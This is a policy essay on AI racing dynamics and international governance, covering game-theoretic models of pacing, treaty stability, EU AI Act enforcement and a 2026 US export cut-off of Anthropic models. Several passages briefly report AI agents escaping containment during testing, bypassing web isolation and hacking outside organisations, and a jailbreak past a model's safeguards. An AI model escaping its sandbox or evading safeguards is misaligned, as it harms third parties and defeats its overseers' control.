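Let δ be a firm's patience, meaning the value it places now on a profit of 1 in the next period. A firm that keeps to the agreement earns 1/N in every period, worth (1/N)/(1 − δ) in total, while a firm that cheats earns 1. The agreement can therefore last only if δ is at least 1 − 1/N.

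Detection delays make the condition stricter. If cheating stays hidden for k periods, the cheater takes the whole profit in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/N. In the last column below, a period is one month and patience (δ) is 0.95.

| Parties | Minimum patience with detection after one period | Longest hidden cheating the agreement can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 7 months |
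| 6 | 0.83 | 3 months |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2 months |

Extra parties make the agreement harder to keep here because each party's share of the profit from cooperation shrinks, while the reward for cheating stays the same. More parties also mean more false alarms. If each lab has an independent 5% chance per year of wrongly appearing to cheat, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given year is 14% with three labs and 40% with ten. If the agreed response to cheating is to race forever, a single false alarm ends the agreement.

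Some of the formula's assumptions fail for AI. A firm that undercuts its rivals loses its advantage once they match its price, but a lab that secretly develops faster keeps its lead after the others find out. Labs that punish a cheater by racing also increase their own risk of catastrophe, which makes the threat less credible. The contest may also end. If there is a 15% chance in each period that one lab wins for good, patience can't exceed 0.85, which is enough for six parties but not for ten.

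The cartel formula also leaves out a reason for restraint. A lab that breaks a speed limit on AI development exposes itself to the danger it creates, whereas a firm that cuts its price doesn't risk destroying the market. That exposure can make restraint worthwhile even for labs that care only about profit.

### A safety threshold that moves

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds this shared danger to a model of two profit-maximising firms. Each firm can set its development speed anywhere from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutional preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and the risk may grow the further above it that firm goes. A disaster would permanently end both firms'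 profits.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm using the racing strategy always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level with each other race until they reach the threshold, then advance only as fast as the threshold moves. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. When one firm is behind the other, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses whether to wait or keep going.

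The choice between racing and pacing depends on how capability affects profit. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, while its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, which is smaller than α. The firms discount future profits at rate r. For simplicity, suppose the annual risk above the threshold is a constant λ.

If both firms race from the threshold, each one's profit grows at α − β until a disaster. Per unit of current profit, racing is then worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). If both pace, profit grows at only g(α − β), but there is no risk, so pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

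λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α. These two costs divide the possible levels of risk into three regions.

Suppose α is 0.4, β is 0.3, g is 0.5 and r is 0.2, values invented to make the arithmetic easy. Slowing down together then costs 5% of profit growth a year, and slowing down alone costs 20%. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither firm would gain by changing its own strategy alone.

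| Annual risk above the threshold | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Strategies that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.7 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 10% | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 25% | 2.9 | 6.7 | Pacing |

At a risk of 3%, either firm would abandon a pact because it has too little to fear. At 25%, a leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. At 10%, both firms would prefer to slow down, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

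If the labs can see each other's progress and start level on the threshold, the inequality determines whether pacing can be an equilibrium. It doesn't guarantee that they will pace, because racing is also an equilibrium until the risk exceeds (1 − g)α. Where both are equilibria, an agreement could help simply by convincing each lab that the other will hold back.

Intense rivalry widens the middle region, where an agreement is worth having but can fail through mistrust. If profit depends almost entirely on being ahead, β is close to α, so slowing down together costs almost nothing, while slowing down alone costs as much as before. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries of the region. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the middle region moves from 5–20% to 2.5–10%.

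An agreement can also come too late. At a risk of 10%, two evenly matched firms that have passed the threshold would pause for at most a little over two years to let safety research catch up. If the research needed longer, they would rather keep racing, because they would lose too much growth and face too much danger while they waited.

The model also applies to the European complaint about catching up. Under the pacing strategy, the firm that is behind always races, so Mistral could refuse to slow down without breaking such an arrangement, as long as it stopped racing once it drew level. The leader would have to let it catch up. Amodei, by contrast, presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. Followers could therefore catch up more easily in the equilibrium where the leader waits for its rival than under his plan.

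### Hidden progress

Labs use their best models internally before they release them, so a rival may not learn of a breach until months later. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume that rivals see only what a firm deploys. In their model, a cheater can build a lead during the lag that its rival can never close, because both firms race at the same speed once the rival finds out.

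In the example above, pacing survives a lag of up to about 28 months when the risk is 10%. At 6%, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, it fails if the lag is more than about five months. When the risk is high enough that slowing down would be worthwhile even without an agreement, pacing can survive any lag. If the risk is too low for joint pacing to beat joint racing, pacing fails however short the lag is.

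Embedded evaluators could therefore catch unsafe practices and, if they reported internal progress promptly, also let each lab slow down with less fear that its rival was secretly racing. This is a reason to start with the part of Amodei's plan that Delangue accepts, but the evaluators would also have to work in any foreign lab whose progress the others feared.

Knowing more about rivals can also do harm. In the military technology race that Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled, states take more risks when they discover they are closely matched and fewer when they discover a large gap. Whether disclosure reduces risk overall depends on which discovery is more likely and how much each changes behaviour. These states choose how much safety to sacrifice with no agreement to enforce, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see. Disclosure is therefore most useful once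 labs have agreed what they will do if a rival speeds up. Without such an agreement, learning that a national lab has caught up could make everyone hurry.

Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, and it is unclear how far its results extend to larger groups. With three labs, two could keep racing while the third waited, so a pause by one leading lab might not improve safety at all. More labs would also mean more places to hide progress. But when many rivals slow down together, each lab benefits from all the others' restraint. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but they don't show what would happen if France or South Korea joined the race.

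### Why large treaties tend to be shallow

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett examined which treaties countries would keep without a world government to enforce them. He found that a treaty can hold many countries only when they gain little more from cooperating than from acting separately. When the potential gain is large, countries are also more tempted to stay out and benefit from others' efforts.

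A standard version of the problem has ten identical countries. Each unit of effort by one country raises every country's payoff by 1, and a country that makes q units lowers its own payoff by q²/2. A country acting alone makes 1 unit of effort. Members of a treaty choose the level that is best for the group, so each of k members makes k units.

| Treaty members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
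|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

If three countries have joined, none of them gains by leaving. A fourth would get 14 by joining and 15.5 by staying out, so the treaty stops growing at three. The stable treaty would still have three members if there were twenty countries or a hundred, even though cooperation becomes more valuable as the number of countries grows.

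Negotiators can try to solve this with a minimum-participation clause, which keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough countries have ratified it. If the treaty needs all ten, a country that refuses gets 9.5 instead of 50, so each has a reason to sign. But the others may not be willing to let the treaty fail. If one country refuses and the other nine go ahead, each of the nine still gets 41.5, far more than with no treaty. The country that refused gets 81.5, so a country that expects the others to go ahead will stay out.

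A partial treaty is less useful in an AI race than it is for pollution. If three countries cut their emissions, the air is somewhat cleaner whatever other countries do. But if three labs slow down and a fourth, equally capable lab keeps going, the first three may have given up their position without preventing a catastrophe. This also makes free-riding less appealing, since a lab outside the treaty can't count on the others to keep it safe.

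The danger of crossing a known threshold can help countries cooperate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with groups of people who had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Most groups succeeded when they knew how much they needed to contribute, but cooperation collapsed when the amount was uncertain, because no one could tell whether their own contribution would make the difference. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model always know where the safety threshold is, but real labs don't, and governments with different safety institutes might place it at different levels. Agreeing on how to measure danger could therefore matter as much as persuading another country to sign.

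### Ozone and autonomous weapons

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, restrained an industry by limiting chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and aerosols. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, so a large membership doesn't rule out a strict agreement.

CFC production was concentrated when talks on the Montreal Protocol began. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, so negotiators could reach most of the supply through a few companies and governments. The treaty took effect only after at least eleven parties, together responsible for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. A similar rule for AI might let an agreement take effect once the countries that host most frontier training had joined, without waiting for every government.

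Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting to them. Each country that joined shrank the market open to outsiders, which gave them more reason to join instead of free-riding. From 1990, a fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch away from CFCs. If a group of governments controlled access to chips or to the best AI models, it could offer similar rewards and penalties.

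The comparison with AI has limits. The American government estimated that restricting CFCs was worth far more to the United States than it cost, even if no other country acted. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this resembles the high-risk region, where a party benefits from restraint even without a promise from anyone else. Substitutes for CFCs were also becoming available, and CFC manufacturers could sell them instead. Nobody has yet found a substitute for frontier AI that gives governments the same economic and military advantages without the danger.

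Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, have gone much more slowly. Governments discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva for 13 years before agreeing on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules. *The Science Diplomat* reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

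The weapons convention that hosts these talks has more than 120 member countries and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Under that rule, an extra party can only make agreement harder. If each of ten governments independently had a 90% chance of accepting a text, there would be only a 35% chance that all ten accepted it. By contrast, if members of the Montreal Protocol can't reach consensus on tightening an existing limit, a two-thirds majority can tighten it for every member.

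The number of countries is probably not the main reason for the 13 years, however. Two of the states most able to build the weapons opposed binding rules, and they would have been just as reluctant in a smaller group. Governments that want a ban could leave the consensus forum, as supporters of the 1997 landmine treaty did. Those supporters finished their treaty in little more than a year, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. A quick treaty on frontier AI would restrain almost nobody if the countries with the leading labs did not join.

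### Small shares and capable outsiders

The cartel formula depends only on the number of parties because it assumes they all have equal shares. If shares differ, a party keeps to the agreement only when its share is at least 1 − δ. Three labs that split the gains 60%, 35% and 5% therefore need a patience (δ) of at least 0.95, compared with 0.9 for ten equal labs. A new national lab with a small share could make an agreement as fragile as if many more labs had joined. The others could discourage it from cheating by giving it something else to lose, such as access to their models or chips. But a government that founded the lab to avoid depending on foreign access may put little value on that access.

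An agreement is also harder to keep when governments want different outcomes. Two states that each want a military lead could find it harder to keep a limit on how fast they develop AI than five that only want a reliable supply of it. Verification, perhaps by monitoring chips, can reassure governments that others are complying, but it can't make them want the same outcome.

A smaller coalition could go ahead without the countries that refuse to join. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that such a coalition is too narrow for risks on the scale Amodei describes, and favours a United Nations process and a certifying body with broader legitimacy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues instead propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict large training runs and dangerous research, with verification to make up for their lack of trust. How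 much a narrow coalition can achieve depends on its lead over the most capable outsider.

Suppose the leading labs slow to half speed while an outsider seven months behind continues at full speed. The outsider catches up after 14 months. The leaders make seven months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain seven months for safety work. If they stop completely, the outsider catches up after seven months, and they again gain seven. A coalition that keeps a limit only until an outsider catches up gains as much time as its original lead, however strict the limit is.

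Epoch AI measured an average Chinese lag of seven months, so American labs acting alone would fall short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. This helps explain why he combines pacing with chip controls, which could lengthen the lead but make China less willing to cooperate. The calculation is too pessimistic if followers depend on copying the leaders, because the followers would then slow down too.

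The same arithmetic applies to a new national lab. If China joined the agreement but a French lab two months behind the frontier stayed outside, the members could gain only two months of extra time before it caught up. A French lab two years behind would leave them time for everything Amodei asks for, as long as no other outsider was closer to the frontier.

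## Which governments can bind a lab

If a lab breaks a promise to slow down, its rivals can do little except speed up too. A government can fine the lab, shut down its data centres or prosecute its managers, so it can enforce a limit the lab would rather drop. Few governments can do all of this to any one lab, and most can do only some of it from abroad.

### Powers that cross a border

| What the government controls | Strongest use | Does it work on a lab based elsewhere? |
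|---|---|---|
| The company's legal registration | Order it to stop training or releasing a model anywhere in the world | No |
| Staff | Question or prosecute them | Only those who live in or visit the country |
| Machines | Inspect a data centre or cut its power | Only those in the country |
| Access to customers | Fine the lab or ban its product | Yes, while the lab wants those customers |
| Exports | Refuse to supply chips or other inputs | Yes, while the lab can't get them elsewhere |

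The US government has all five forms of leverage over the leading American labs, and its export licences for chips also give it influence over many foreign labs. A country with no lab, no large data centres and no chip industry has leverage only through labs' access to its customers.

Italy has twice used data-protection law against AI companies. In March 2023 its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI, which had a business in Italy to protect, blocked ChatGPT there, added age checks and privacy notices, and restored service within a month. In January 2025 the authority questioned DeepSeek, which had little to lose in Italy and replied that it did not operate there and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models.

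The size of a country's market also limits what its government can demand. Suppose a lab earns 20% of its profits in one country. It will accept a rule that costs it 5% of its profits, but if the rule costs 30%, it does better to leave. Requirements for testing and incident reports probably cost little enough for labs to accept. A limit on how fast a lab can develop AI could cost it far more than any one foreign market is worth if a rival took the lead as a result. Governments can demand more by acting together, since a lab that left would lose all their markets at once, and none of them needs a lab of its own to take part.

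### What one home government can do

Because the leading labs are all American, Congress could pass a law limiting how fast they develop AI, and the courts would enforce it. The same law could give the labs the exemption from competition rules that Amodei has asked for. If the leading labs were in several countries, each legislature could wait for the others to act first.

The White House can move quickly, as it did in June when it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models. An executive order that month also provided for government review of frontier models before release. But after industry objected, the review period fell from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30 in the signed order, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

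Congress has done less. A draft Senate bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September, negotiations between the parties had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Earlier that month, John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance an "AI Emergency Button Act" but failed to get it (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). A Republican objection then stopped a safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Unanimous consent is a shortcut that any one senator can block, just as any one country can block a treaty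 that requires consensus.

The labs signed a voluntary pact instead. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. All six companies are American. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls and audits:

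1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and tries to stop them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

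The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that several of the practices were already in place at the six companies and had not always worked. For example, the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

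The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and their accord allows for laws later. Amodei called it "a start". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as finished.

The accord was easy to arrange because the labs were all in one country. Seven people had to sign, and no foreign ministry had to approve the text. But their home government did not want to turn the accord into law, and when all the labs share a home government, no other government can do so instead.

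California has less power but has used it more firmly. SB 53, a 2025 state law, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Senate draft would have overridden state laws, so a single national rule could have replaced a binding state rule with a weaker one.

Still, political opinion can change quickly after an accident. If Congress acted in response to a disaster, a single law could bind every leading lab. If frontier labs were spread across five countries, five governments would have to act, including some whose countries the disaster might not have affected.

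### Europe's reach without a frontier lab

The European Union owns no frontier lab, but its AI Act binds the American ones. The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are established, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

The EU AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A company based outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative inside it, so that officials have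 a local contact.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Meta refused to sign, complaining that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" (Kroet, 2025). The European Commission's list of signatories does not include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai, the Chinese developers closest to the frontier.

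A company that refuses to sign the EU code of practice still has to obey the EU AI Act. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it must show compliance some other way and can expect more requests for information. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories can expect smaller fines.

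The Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. As Christoph explains, the office can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order the company to reduce the danger or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model from the European market. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

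The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that this would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. But 3% of annual turnover is only eleven days' revenue, which a lab might accept for a lead over its rivals. Losing a market that supplies 20% of revenue would cost the lab 73 days' revenue a year, so the power to withdraw a model is the bigger threat. The Commission has begun to mention this power in public. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's runaway agents in September, a spokesman answered that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

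The EU's AI Office has begun formal enforcement by requesting information. It sent its first requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged them insufficient.

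A gap in the Act may hinder the investigation. The agents escaped during testing, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers testing. The Commission's guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run, so the Act would cover the development of any model later sold in Europe. A model that a lab uses only inside its own offices in California would be much harder to cover.

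Staffing also limits the AI Office, which has 38 people in its safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission wants 38 more staff, but that depends on the 2027 budget.

The labs' home government can also push back. Soares recounts that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". An order to withdraw an American model would probably provoke a stronger response. Europe's power over a foreign lab therefore depends partly on how much trade conflict its governments will tolerate.

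In July 2026 an EU amendment called the Digital Omnibus softened other parts of the Act. It postponed the rules for many "high-risk" uses, such as AI in hiring, education and credit scoring, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns against reading this as a general pause. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force, and the Omnibus gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The leading labs have since released newer models that don't get the extra time.

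### When the regulator has a champion

Europe's rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built, nearly didn't become law. In the autumn of 2023, negotiators were close to agreeing on binding duties for the most capable models. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties in a joint paper, proposing instead that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The three governments wanted the law to cover uses of AI, not the underlying models.

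In November 2023, France and Germany each had a young company to protect. France's Mistral was about six months old and raising money. Its co-founders included Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022 and now argued publicly against strict rules for models. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, also said the law should regulate applications. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which announced more than $500 million in funding that month from investors including SAP and Bosch.

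Mistral and Aleph Alpha seem to have had some influence, judging by the timing, their access and the match between their demands and their governments' position. President Emmanuel Macron made the connection himself days after the negotiators reached a deal in December, when he praised Mistral and warned against regulating things that Europe would then no longer produce.

Mistral may not have been decisive, however. Italy took the same position without a comparable company. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had lobbied for lighter rules on general-purpose models long before Mistral had a product, and Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, belonged to a party sceptical of regulation in general. Mistral may have given these governments a good public argument for something they already wanted. The campaign also succeeded only partly, since the final Act contains binding duties for models, with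 the strictest applying only to those above a threshold that few models passed at the time.

A national champion can matter even if it lobbies no better than Google, because its government votes on EU laws. Most EU laws need a qualified majority of governments, and four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population can block one. France, Germany and Italy have about 47%, so they needed only one more government to block the AI Act. Because the Act applies the same rules to every provider, any exemption France won for Mistral would have applied to OpenAI too.

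Public investment could strengthen this incentive, because a ministry that had spent billions on a lab would lose money as well as prestige if a regulator withdrew the lab's model. France's refusal to support a slowdown in September 2026 fits the same pattern. Mistral's record is more mixed. In July 2025 its chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act, but the company signed the full code of practice, which Meta refused to sign.

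American labs are national champions as well. The White House shortened its review of new models after industry objected, and it attacks foreign regulators that fine American companies. The US government already has this conflict of interest, and moving a frontier lab to Europe would spread it to a regulator that is now fairly free of it.

### Threats to leave

A lab can also put pressure on a government by threatening to move. In May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. In 2024, OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The governor vetoed the bill the next month but gave other reasons. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California while the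 state's attorney general was examining the company's restructuring plan. OpenAI again said it had no plans to leave.

None of these threats led to a move, and no frontier lab is known to have changed countries to escape safety rules. A lab that moved would have to persuade hundreds of scarce researchers to come along, and it would still need chips, electricity and investors. Companies more often withhold a product from a market. In 2024, for example, Meta kept some of its models that handle images as well as text out of the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty.

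Data centres are easier to redirect, at least before construction. Singapore paused approvals for new ones between 2019 and 2022 because of the land and electricity they used, and many developers built in Johor, just across the Malaysian border. A government that tried to inspect training runs could lose projects in the same way.

A government can sometimes still have power over a company that has moved abroad. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, makes AI agents using other companies' models. It moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, but when Meta agreed to buy it, China's commerce ministry still opened a review under Chinese export-control law.

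Today a frontier lab that wanted to leave the United States would have few places to go. If a dozen countries had large data centres, experienced researchers and public money for AI, a lab's threat to leave would be easier to believe. Governments could weaken such threats by agreeing on minimum rules before they start competing for labs.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2019, foreign regulators overruled the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the safety of an American aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes had crashed within five months, off Indonesia and in Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The FAA had approved the aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees, and other countries had largely relied on the FAA's judgement.

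China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after its second crash. Indonesia did the same that day, and Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on the 12th. That evening the FAA said it still had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on the 13th, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data. The foreign groundings surely made the FAA's earlier position harder to hold, though they may not have changed its decision.

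A country could close its airspace to a Boeing plane without having an aircraft maker of its own, as long as it had an agency with the legal power to do so and the willingness to disagree with the FAA. Singapore, Indonesia and Australia built no competing airliner, yet they acted as fast as China and the EU, whose own manufacturers, Comac and Airbus, stood to gain from Boeing's trouble.

Reviewing the repair required more skill. The European aviation regulator examined Boeing's changes itself and let the aircraft return in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA did. It added conditions, including a procedure for pilots to silence a false stall warning. European officials could review the changes partly because they had spent years certifying Airbus aircraft. A domestic industry can therefore help train a regulator's staff, even if it also gives the regulator something to protect.

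In AI, a government can get some of that expertise without owning a lab. Britain's safety institute has hired researchers from leading companies, including Google DeepMind, whose London office helped increase the local supply of researchers. Because that supply depends on where researchers work, a country could get much of the benefit by hosting a foreign lab's staff.

Aviation regulators could prevent 737 MAX crashes in their countries by closing their airspace to the plane. AI regulators can't protect their territory this way. If the EU withdrew an American model from its market, the lab could still run it in the United States, and an agent that escaped could attack a server in Europe.

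## Whether more centres check concentrated power

A government that can restrain every leading lab can also decide who may use what those labs build. People who want frontier labs in more countries think this is too much power for Washington to hold alone. They make several arguments, and evidence for one may not support the others.

### The case for several centres

The broadest argument is that no single government or company should control the most capable systems. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, made this argument in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), which proposes a network of publicly overseen labs in several countries. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) describes the underlying fear that, if frontier systems become powerful enough, countries without their own will be at the mercy of those who own them.

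Having an alternative supplier is a more modest goal. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, told a G7 meeting in June that democracies should produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable, according to Newsday (2026). Gomez would profit from such a policy, but a country that buys all its AI from one place has good reason to want another option.

Bengio also wanted several labs in case one of them failed. That only helps if the labs make different mistakes. If they copy one another, a flaw that one misses will probably get past the rest.

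The remaining argument is that states with their own AI may carry more weight in negotiations. Chatham House presents sovereign AI as a way for a country to influence the technology as well as use it, and warns that a superpower's junior partners have little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is more sceptical, arguing that AI will frustrate hopes of strategic autonomy and may widen the gap between middle powers and great powers.

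One lab can meet the conditions of some of these arguments but not others. Mistral, for example, is already an alternative supplier, but American companies still control the most capable systems.

### The June 2026 cut-off

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the company would add about 150 more organisations, based in over 15 countries. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who says the company had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected.

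Then researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury secretary about it on 11 June. The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. By ten that evening, Anthropic had taken both models offline.

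Accounts differ on what the letter ordered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and much of the press reported a ban. According to a more exact description in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter didn't forbid Americans to use the models, and they lost access only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality.

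The reasons are less clear. Officials told Anthropic they were acting in response to the jailbreak. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, said Dario Amodei had refused to fix it. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had argued other public models could do the same.

A second explanation is concern about Chinese access. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. However, the letter's legal grounds included the risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Herrera and Nolan also recount a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had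 lost officials' trust by adding about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of Chinese ties. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said the suspicion had no basis.

Some experts instead saw the June order as further political punishment, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied any connection.

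The first two explanations are compatible. The jailbreak explains the timing, and the worry about China helps explain why, according to the *Post*, the National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before Fable came out. The evidence that the order was a punishment is circumstantial, though the earlier feud can't have made the talks easier. There is little evidence that the order targeted America's allies. Leicht calls them collateral damage of a domestic decision, and Christakis (2026), a law professor at Grenoble, rejects the claim that the order was a deliberate "kill switch" against them.

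It is also doubtful that this jailbreak justified the response. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but anyone with access to those models could check it.

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a group of trusted partners from the licence rule for Mythos. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 American companies and agencies. On 30 June the department withdrew the rule for both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. But Anthropic was still working with the government on when its foreign partners could regain access to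 Mythos. By then it had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted harmless coding work more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a milder version of this. On 26 June the company released the model only to a small group of partners, about 20 organisations according to The Stack, whose names it had shared with the government. Park (2026), in *The Federal Gate*, quotes a memo in which Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Winter-Levy says the government barred a public release, whereas OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a request that the company accepted but did not want to become the norm. On the available evidence it was a request, but OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown. The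 government later dropped this restriction too.

The courts were another possible check on Washington. The Commerce Department had long advised companies that letting someone use software remotely was not an export, and Mayer Brown considers its new position unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the controls ended after 18 days, which left very little time for a court to act.

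### How allied governments responded

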